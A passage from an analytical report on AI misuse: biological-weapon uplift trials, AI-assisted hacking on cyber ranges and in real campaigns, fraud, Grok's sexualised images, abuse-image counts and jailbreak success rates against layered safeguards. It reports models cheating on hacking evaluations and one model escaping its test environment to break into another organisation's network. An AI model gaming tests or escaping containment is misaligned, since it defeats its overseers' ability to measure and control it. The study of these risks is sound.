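| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview, which had its safeguards removed, did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a procedure that would have worked. The best procedure had two critical failures, and Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 failures would be notable. The groups were small, and the biologists with Opus 4.6 had more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their 16 hours over an extra day. Differences of one or two failures may therefore reflect who took part or how the trial was run. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the model did about as well alone as with a person.

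Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to try to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help, and to rate how much it added. A score of 0 meant it provided no more than a textbook or a simple search would, and 4 meant it offered insight that few experts in the world could. The median score was 2, which meant the model would save an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists found it very good at summarising research from several fields, but it tended to propose complicated plans over simple ones and to elaborate on a user's bad idea instead of challenging it.

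Several of them thought the model helped most in subjects they knew least about. One warned that this could be an illusion, because people are worse at spotting mistakes outside their own field. Novices could become overconfident for the same reason. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices who said they were completely sure of an answer were right less than half the time, with or without AI.

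Anthropic uses two thresholds for these risks. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known type of weapon. It crosses the second if it can significantly help a team backed by experts make a new type that could do far more damage than Covid-19. For both thresholds, the company measures the model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023.

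Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below the second threshold because of its weak scientific judgement. Two months later, it said Mythos 5 was also below this threshold, but called this a "much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

Judgements like these depend on only a few people. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence for the next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, noted that the main evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and that only three assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. Different experts might have reached a different conclusion.

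### Scientists who hid who they were

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as the company knew, no other business had published such evidence about its own customers. The users were all working scientists rather than novices. They were in places where Anthropic does not offer its models, and they or their suppliers concealed the users' locations. The company does not claim that any of them meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

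In the first case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a service that gave covert access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, some of them connected to military institutions. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and later used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse.

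The second case involved a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about a virus that could cause a pandemic if it adapted to people. Because of filters on the stronger models, the researcher could use only the weakest ones, which Anthropic thinks provided mostly clerical help. In the third case, Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application for virus research in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it.

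In the last two cases, which concerned toxins, Claude helped largely without interruption. This was because Anthropic had built its filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these researchers were designing new molecules that might become painkillers or poisons. One of them told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

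These cases are weak evidence that AI has brought a biological attack closer, and Anthropic does not present them as evidence of that. When the company reviewed a month of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that trained people with laboratories will hide who they are to use these models. They are of little use for estimating how many novices have tried something similar, because Anthropic chose five notable examples from its own customers.

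Sandberg and Nelson's model of long chains of difficult steps also suggests that capable institutions are the more likely source of a harmful release. A filter for obviously dangerous questions is poorly suited to such institutions, because a skilled scientist's questions look like medical research and often are part of it. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer AI's strongest biological abilities is to vet the people who use them.

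Checking qualifications would not be enough, since everyone in the five cases was a working scientist. The company would also have to judge their employers and the purpose of the research, which the scientists themselves may not know. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

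## Whether AI lets individuals attack computer systems like experts

The novices in the Active Site trial had to carry out a model's advice by hand, and most of them failed. Breaking into a computer network, however, consists mostly of reading text, writing programs and typing commands, so an AI agent can do the work itself as well as explain it.

### The stages of an intrusion

An attacker who wants a company's customer records can rarely get to them directly. A stolen password might open one employee's email, while the records are on another machine that only a few administrators can use. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides this kind of attack into seven stages. The examples in the table come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also described the five cases of scientists using Claude.

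| Stage | What the attacker does | What attackers used AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Building lists of people to deceive |
| Initial access | Gets into one account or machine | Writing a program that exploited a flaw in website software |
| Foothold | Makes sure of staying in | Altering malicious software until security products no longer detected it |
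| Credential access | Obtains passwords or digital keys | Collecting more than 2,100 sets of keys to corporate accounts in 34 hours |
| Privilege escalation | Gains an administrator's powers | Turning one stolen key into full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours |
| Lateral movement | Moves on to other machines | Running commands inside victims' networks |
| Objective | Takes control, or takes the data | Copying and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files |

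These examples come from several groups, but together they cover every stage of an attack, and an attacker has to complete them all. Someone who could break into a website but didn't know how to reach the database used to need a partner who did. An agent can now do that step, or take a general goal and work through several stages by itself. In Anthropic's cases, people still chose the victims, reviewed what the agents returned and decided how to make money from it.

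### From a weak network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses simulated company networks called "cyber ranges" to measure whether a model can complete a whole attack by itself. The attack on one of these ranges, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network is small and poorly secured, nobody defends it, and its designers left a route in for the model to find.

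In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. In AISI's tests, it succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker can try again after a failure. If each attempt is independent and has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 per cent. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

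OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. A developer could therefore produce a model that is good at hacking without trying to.

Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9-fold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models then exceeded the projections.

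AISI built a harder cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, so a model has to find its own way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the network in every completed run, without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the times and costs.

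| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that people spent five months building the network. Some news coverage compared those five months with the five-hour run, but the comparison doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

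The model succeeded in all twelve runs, but it might not always succeed, even on this network. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. But the lone hacker in RAND's scheme, with up to $10,000 to spend, could afford 59 runs at the median cost.

AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, however, so that hacker could not buy the version it tested. OpenAI told the Guardian that it had since launched the model with tighter safeguards, and it offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The test therefore measures what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards, or with an equally capable open-weight model, if one existed.

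A more serious limitation of the test is that Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond to them. A team would have plenty of time to notice a 15-hour attack, and the test did not measure whether the models could avoid detection. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 notes, this gave the models less to search but also fewer ways in.

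A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models may be capable of more than this range required.

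OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if the model can, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports that rating for both models.

A model that succeeds on one hardened network can still fail on other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so these labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

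Test scores can also be too high. In July AISI reported that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that finds a shortcut through a test may get credit for an attack it could not carry out elsewhere.

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Alexander Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests in summer 2026, though nobody wanted them to. They mostly used basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. According to Booz Allen Hamilton, in July one model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. These were malfunctions rather than misuse, but they show that models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones.

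### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined what attackers asked a model to do, rather than what a model could do for them in tests. It studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for an attack. Sixty-nine per cent used it to help build tools, mainly malicious software, while only 6.5 per cent (54 accounts) used it to move through a victim's network. In the second half of the year, requests to build tools fell by 12 per cent and requests to find other accounts on a victim's system rose by about 9 per cent, which suggests a modest move towards using AI during attacks.

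Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and the actual or possible impact. Security analysts more often multiply such factors, because an attack with no chance of causing damage poses no risk. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that an account would still stand out if one factor were missing or unclear.

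Suppose each of the three factors is worth up to ten points. Someone with clear criminal intent (eight points) gets a lot of help writing malicious software (eight points) but never uses it (zero points). Multiplying the points gives zero, while adding them gives 16 out of 30. Adding makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, but it means that a high score does not predict that an attack will succeed, and the average score does not measure damage.

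The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks more easily. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Changes in detection could explain much of the rise in the share of riskier accounts. Suppose Anthropic studied 100 riskier accounts and 200 low-risk ones in the first half, making a third of them riskier. If its investigators then spent less time on minor cases and studied only 80 low-risk accounts in the second half, the riskier share would rise to 56 per cent even if the number of riskier accounts stayed at 100. What people asked for also changed, which is evidence that detection isn't the whole explanation, but that change was small and the most common methods stayed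 much the same.

Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in skill account for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the rest of the score. If only experts could do dangerous things with AI, the correlation should be much stronger.

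The weak correlation between skill and risk fits the idea that AI lets less skilled people do dangerous work, but it could also be partly due to how the accounts were chosen. Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. Unskilled people who asked for nothing very dangerous would be less likely to be in that sample. Leaving them out removes many cases of low skill and low risk, so skill appears to matter less than it does. The score may also weaken the correlation, because experts often need less help from the model and so might score lower on its contribution.

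The study also covers only one company, whose own safety classifiers feed into the scores. It misses anyone who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer. Most importantly, it does not measure uplift, because it has no comparison group to show what these 832 people would have done without Claude.

### One person doing the work of a team

In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14. The attacker took about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from one campaign platform.

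The hacktivist then used Claude to build a search engine that combined the stolen material with tens of millions of entries from earlier leaks, and published it on the dark web. Visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month using stolen access keys, so other customers paid for the AI.

This case comes closest to the fear that AI lets individuals attack like experts, because building and running all this would once have taken several specialists. But Anthropic does not report how skilled the attacker was beforehand. The attacker tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back, an idea that might have come from an experienced hacker or from a model.

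CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes another operation to two Chinese undergraduates, but according to Anthropic they were part of a larger group. They were studying computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations. Its agents searched for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. AI seems to have helped people at the start of their careers work like a larger and more senior team, but this doesn't show that it can turn a beginner into an expert.

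A third set of attackers were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One of them broke into a software company and used that access to steal data from about 200 of its customers. Operators in these cases often set a general goal and let the AI work out the rest, and Anthropic thinks many did not understand the systems they were stealing from. Attackers no longer seem to need to know how a victim's network works, at least if they already know how to sell or ransom what they find.

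Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and says they are not typical misuse. It also reports that none of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones. All the hacking cases involved models weaker than Mythos or Fable, so they may understate what an attacker could do with the strongest models of late 2026.

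Anthropic also benefits from evidence that its models can do the work of a hacking team, because it makes them look powerful and supports the company's policy of vetting who may use the strongest ones. But the company gains little from admitting that criminals used its product to rob people. The factual details of its account are probably more reliable than the claim that such campaigns would have needed "many skilled operators" a year earlier, for which Anthropic offers no comparison.

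### What others have seen

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with attacks and sells no AI models, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving software that lets AI agents run attacks. Much of this software was made for security teams to test their own defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and states were using it.

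It is less clear that the total number of attacks has risen. In September, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but Martin noted that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported much the same in early November. These observations are compatible with the NCSC's later warning, because existing attackers may be switching to AI. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a year starts using AI for half of them, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 50 while the total stays at 100.

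The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual report on data breaches is not a fully independent check on the banned-accounts study, because Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of the data behind that study.

The NCSC's description of the attacks is also more modest than Anthropic's. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them no capabilities that a typical attacker would lack. The agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. Expert intruders usually try to stay hidden, so this evidence suggests that AI has made ordinary attackers faster and more persistent without giving them all of an expert's skills. The NCSC cautions that future tools may be stealthier.

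The NCSC attributes attackers' lower costs largely to publicly available attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Open models and resellers both weaken a developer's control, because people can run an open-weight model without an account or conceal their identity by using someone else's account through a reseller.

### When both sides have the same tools

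AI tools that help attackers find flaws in software also help defenders find and fix them. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. He added that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Guru and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, partly because developers can find mistakes before they release a program.

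Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because AI systems that defend a network by themselves are not yet reliable enough. An attacker whose agent runs the wrong command usually loses a few dollars and tries again, but if a hospital's defensive agent mistakes a doctor for an intruder and locks the patient records, somebody could be hurt. The hospital therefore needs a person to check the agent's decisions, which slows its response.

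Attackers can also use AI to evade older defences. Security products often detect malicious software by features found in earlier attacks, so attackers used to lose time and money whenever a product began detecting their tools. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents monitor for detection and automatically rebuild the tools until they went undetected. Defences that detect suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying thousands of files, should be harder to evade this way, because an attacker with rebuilt tools still has to copy the files.

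Safeguards can make the imbalance worse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders found frontier models refused their requests. In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refused less. As with Project Glasswing, this helps the organisations that are accepted, but criminals can use open-weight models and free attack software without approval.

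After AISI published the Zero Energy result, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Cheap attacks matter most for small organisations that criminals once ignored. Suppose a small clinic has a one in ten chance of paying a $2,000 ransom. An attack on it would earn $200 on average, far less than a week of a skilled hacker's time costs. If an agent could carry out the attack for $168, the median cost in AISI's test, the attacker would make an average profit of $32.

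The NCSC believes that basic precautions would stop nearly all of the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. These include closing unused accounts and replacing exposed passwords, which a clinic without security staff may never have done.

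## Fraud, sexual images and planned violence

Breaking into a network takes some interest in computers, even with an AI agent to do the work, but faking a voice or a nude photograph takes almost none. Most people who misuse AI in these ways want money, power over someone or sexual pictures, and they do damage because there are so many of them.

Partial defences work much better against this sort of harm than against a catastrophe. A filter that blocks 90 per cent of attempted scams prevents roughly 90 per cent of the losses, but if 100 people could each start an epidemic, stopping 90 of them would still leave ten who could do so.

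Everyday misuse is also relevant to Amodei's argument that motive becomes the main limit on attackers once AI supplies the ability, because it gives some idea of how readily people misuse a tool that is cheap and unlikely to get them punished. But someone who will fake a photograph of a classmate may have no wish to kill anyone, and the skill involved wouldn't help them make a virus.

### Fraud with borrowed voices and faces

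Voice-cloning software can now imitate a person from a recording of them speaking, so a scammer who phones a woman and pretends to be her grandson no longer has to rely on a bad line and her panic. Other programs can make fake videos of a celebrity or chief executive saying things they never said. Chatbots make fraud cheaper and more convincing, because one scammer can use them to hold thousands of conversations, each worded differently.

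The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the best official count for the United States. In 2025 the bureau received 22,364 complaints with a reported link to AI, involving losses of $893 million. That was about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses.

| Type of fraud | Complaints linked to AI | Losses linked to AI | All losses | AI-linked share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
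| Investment | 4,356 | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Fake business emails | 135 | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 574 | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and false trust | 626 | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| **All complaints, including other types** | **22,364** | **$893 million** | **$20,877 million** | **4.3%** |

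Investment scams accounted for 71 per cent of the AI-linked losses. Victims reported losing only a little over $5 million to scams that cloned the voice of a relative in trouble, probably the best-known type of AI scam. People aged 60 and over lost $352 million in AI-linked cases, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Some fraudulent job applicants disguised their voices in online interviews, apparently to get into a company's computer network rather than to take money directly.

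Losses from AI-assisted fraud could be higher than $893 million, since victims may not notice that a message or voice was artificial. The FBI thinks many don't, and points to the gap between the $632 million lost to AI-linked investment scams and the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. But the gap could also exist because most of those scams did not use AI.

AI could also have added much less than $893 million to fraud losses, because that figure includes the whole loss in every AI-linked case. Some of those victims would have believed a scammer who didn't use AI. Nobody knows how much of the money would have gone to fraudsters anyway, but if it was three-quarters, AI added about $223 million.

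Total reported losses rose by 26 per cent from 2024 to 2025, but the FBI had no separate category for AI before 2025, so its figures can't show whether AI caused the increase. The next comparable annual figure, for 2026, is due in 2027.

Much of this fraud is also the work of organisations rather than individuals. Cryptocurrency investment scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes them largely to criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to work as scammers. A chatbot could replace some of that labour. It could also let one person run a scam that once needed many people, although the complaints don't show how often that happens.

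### Grok and the nine days of January

Tools for making fake nude pictures existed well before 2026. Unlike those tools, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had its own account on the social network X. Anyone could ask it to alter a photograph of a real person, and both the request and the result were posted publicly.

Requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December 2025. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Not all of these images were sexual, so three groups estimated the share that were.

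The New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and had people check a selection. It estimated that at least 41 per cent of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, classed 65 per cent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Its estimate of about three million sexualised images included images of men and children, and it counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised.

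AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) supports the lower figure. It found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two gives about 43 per cent, close to the newspaper's 41 per cent.

The estimates for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age could put it outside that range. AI Forensics reported that 2 per cent of its images showed people who looked 18 or younger, four times the Center's rate, but that figure included images that were not sexual.

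AI's contribution is easier to see here than in fraud. The same users had access to other image tools in December, and the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold once the feature became popular. Some of those people might otherwise have made similar pictures in private, but the size of the older trade suggests that few would have. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues.

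Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open-weight models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images. Grok, however, was a hosted product, so its developer could have blocked the requests from the start. The number of images fell sharply when X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January. X later barred users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothes, but Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images in private.

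Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigating. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and said in February that the country's Online Safety Act covered AI chatbots only to a limited extent. It was still publishing updates on the case in October.

### Counting abuse images of children

AI lets offenders blackmail children who refuse to send them sexual images. Offenders once needed a real image, so refusing made a child safer. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of abuse in the United States, has seen offenders respond to a refusal by making a fake. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says the people who make such images are often classmates or adults who know the child. NCMEC identified more than 275 direct victims in 2024 and 2025.

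NCMEC's most widely repeated number, its count of reports linked to generative AI, is a much less informative measure of artificial abuse images. The count rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, but 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, relays Amazon's explanation that its 380,000 reports in the first half of the year came from scanning its AI training data, where it found known images of real victims and no AI-generated material.

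Among the other reports, more than 7,000 concerned people who had made or possessed AI abuse images, and more than 30,000 concerned attempts to make them from a file and a written request. Another 145,000 involved people using AI on existing abuse files without a written request. These total about 182,000, which is 12 per cent of the headline figure and less than 1 per cent of the 21.3 million reports of every kind in NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Another 133,000 reports were too vague to classify.

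Companies also fail to label much of the AI-generated material they report. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted material had marked only about 11,000.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, counts the material its analysts see. Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, up 14 per cent. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) reported that AI videos rose 26,362 per cent to 3,440, which implies that the charity had found just 13 the year before.

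If the two counts are comparable, the number of still images fell by about a third in 2025 as offenders moved to video. It rose again in the first half of 2026, when the IWF found 6,310 AI images, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*).

AI material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation deals with. The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a figure of 491 reports containing realistic AI imagery in 2025, up from 193. The *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* lists 311,610 confirmed reports in total, so about one in 635 contained such imagery. However, a single report can cover a whole website, and realistic fakes can pass for photographs.

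Children's own reports avoid some of these problems. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) covers a helpline that, since 2025, has let children say whether they think an image is fake. It received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures count people who were harmed, although some of the images came from ordinary photo editing and children may have become more willing to report.

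### Asking a chatbot before an attack

On 1 January 2025 a serving US soldier shot himself in a truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using the chatbot to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had supplied only information already on the public internet, along with warnings against illegal acts.

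That May, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. The FBI said in a court filing that he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. The filing was part of a case against another man, whom prosecutors accused of sending the bomber large quantities of chemicals.

Neither case shows much uplift. The Las Vegas attacker belonged to the army's special forces and had training that most people lack. The Palm Springs attacker needed materials that a chatbot could not provide. Both might have found the same information with a search engine. In each case, only the attacker died. The cases show that some people planning violence ask a chatbot for help, and that a warning does not necessarily stop them.

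Investigators usually learn about a suspect's chatbot conversations on planned violence by searching the suspect's devices after an attack or arrest. This makes it hard to work out how often such conversations lead to violence, because nobody counts the people who gave up their plans after a chatbot refused to help or dissuaded them.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

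If the states are right, a chatbot can affect a person's motive as well as their ability. It could increase the number of people who want to kill by feeding delusions, or reduce it by calming people down. Blocking technical questions would have little effect on motive.

### Rockets, drones and one consultant in Mali

Anthropic included conventional weapons in its September 2026 report on misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises six cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile and several other missile designs, and used Claude in place of software engineers. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

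Claude replaced some of the group's programmers, but the group still had to supply everything else, including rockets and somewhere to launch them. Such a group is very different from a person working alone with a laptop. The Russian cases were a little closer to individual misuse, since they included freelancers developing a swarm of attack drones.

In the report's clearest example of one person doing the work of many, a consultant in Mali used Claude in place of an engineering team to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant was working with the state intelligence service, which would explain the access to the country's phone networks. The finished system ran on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

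### A forecast from 2023

In 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* predicted how criminals and terrorists would use the technology. It defined phrases such as "highly likely" as ranges of probability, so some of its predictions can be checked.

| Prediction for the period to 2025 | Probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal use of AI will make scams, impersonation and child abuse images more frequent and sophisticated | 80–90% | Right about abuse images. Scammers adopted AI, but its effect on total fraud is unknown |
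| AI will let less skilled people carry out attacks that were beyond them | 95–100% | Right about fake images, with weaker evidence for hacking |
| AI will fully automate computer hacking | 25–35% | It did not, though some attacks were largely automated by November 2025 |
| Open models will overtake the leading commercial ones | 10–20% | They did not |
| The need for physical supplies will still hold back sophisticated physical attacks | 95–100% | Consistent with Las Vegas and Palm Springs |

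The forecast's broadest claim, that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than create new ones, has held up well. Fraud, blackmail and bomb-making are all old crimes. The prediction about hacking was right for the period it covered but soon went out of date, because in April 2026 a model completed a simulated attack on a whole company network.

The UK government discussed deepfakes mainly as a threat to politics and public trust, and did not mention sexual images of adults, which made up most of the Grok episode. It also associated weak safeguards with open-source models in particular, but Grok belonged to one of the best-funded companies in the industry.

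It expected risks to political systems to become as significant as digital crime by 2025. Anthropic's report is weak evidence against that, because most of the influence campaigns Anthropic caught had attracted few or no real readers, though campaigns that nobody caught may have attracted more.

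## What safeguards can do on hosted and open-weight models

Hosting a model gives its developer the means to prevent misuse, but the developer still has to use them, which xAI at first failed to do with Grok. Most frontier developers now combine several layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses. Someone with a downloaded copy of a model can remove or ignore most of these layers.

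### Refusals and filters

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining dangerous requests. They also attack their own models and train them to resist the attacks that worked. Refusals stop many people who ask openly for something dangerous, but they often fail against a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to get help the model would normally refuse.

Filters are separate programs, usually smaller AI models, that check what the user asks and what the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured how much protection filters add beyond trained refusals on Anthropic's Claude, using a random sample of prompts that testers had written to get past the safeguards.

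| Protection | Share of attack prompts that worked |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Trained refusals | About 14% |
| Refusals and a filter on questions | 2% |
| Refusals and filters on questions and answers | 0.5% |

Without safety training, the model complied with 16 per cent of the prompts, which is the fair baseline for judging the safeguards. Trained refusals prevented only about an eighth of these successful attacks, and the filters stopped nearly all the rest. Together, the layers cut successful attacks by about 97 per cent.

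A determined person will try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 78 per cent of the time against refusals alone, but only 5 per cent of the time against refusals and both filters. A hundred attempts would succeed at least once against the combined safeguards 39 per cent of the time. Real attackers improve their odds by learning from their failures, but a hundred suspicious requests also give the developer a good reason to close the account.

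The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* collected developers' own results for one common type of attack on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates fell slightly over time, but skilled attackers with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time.

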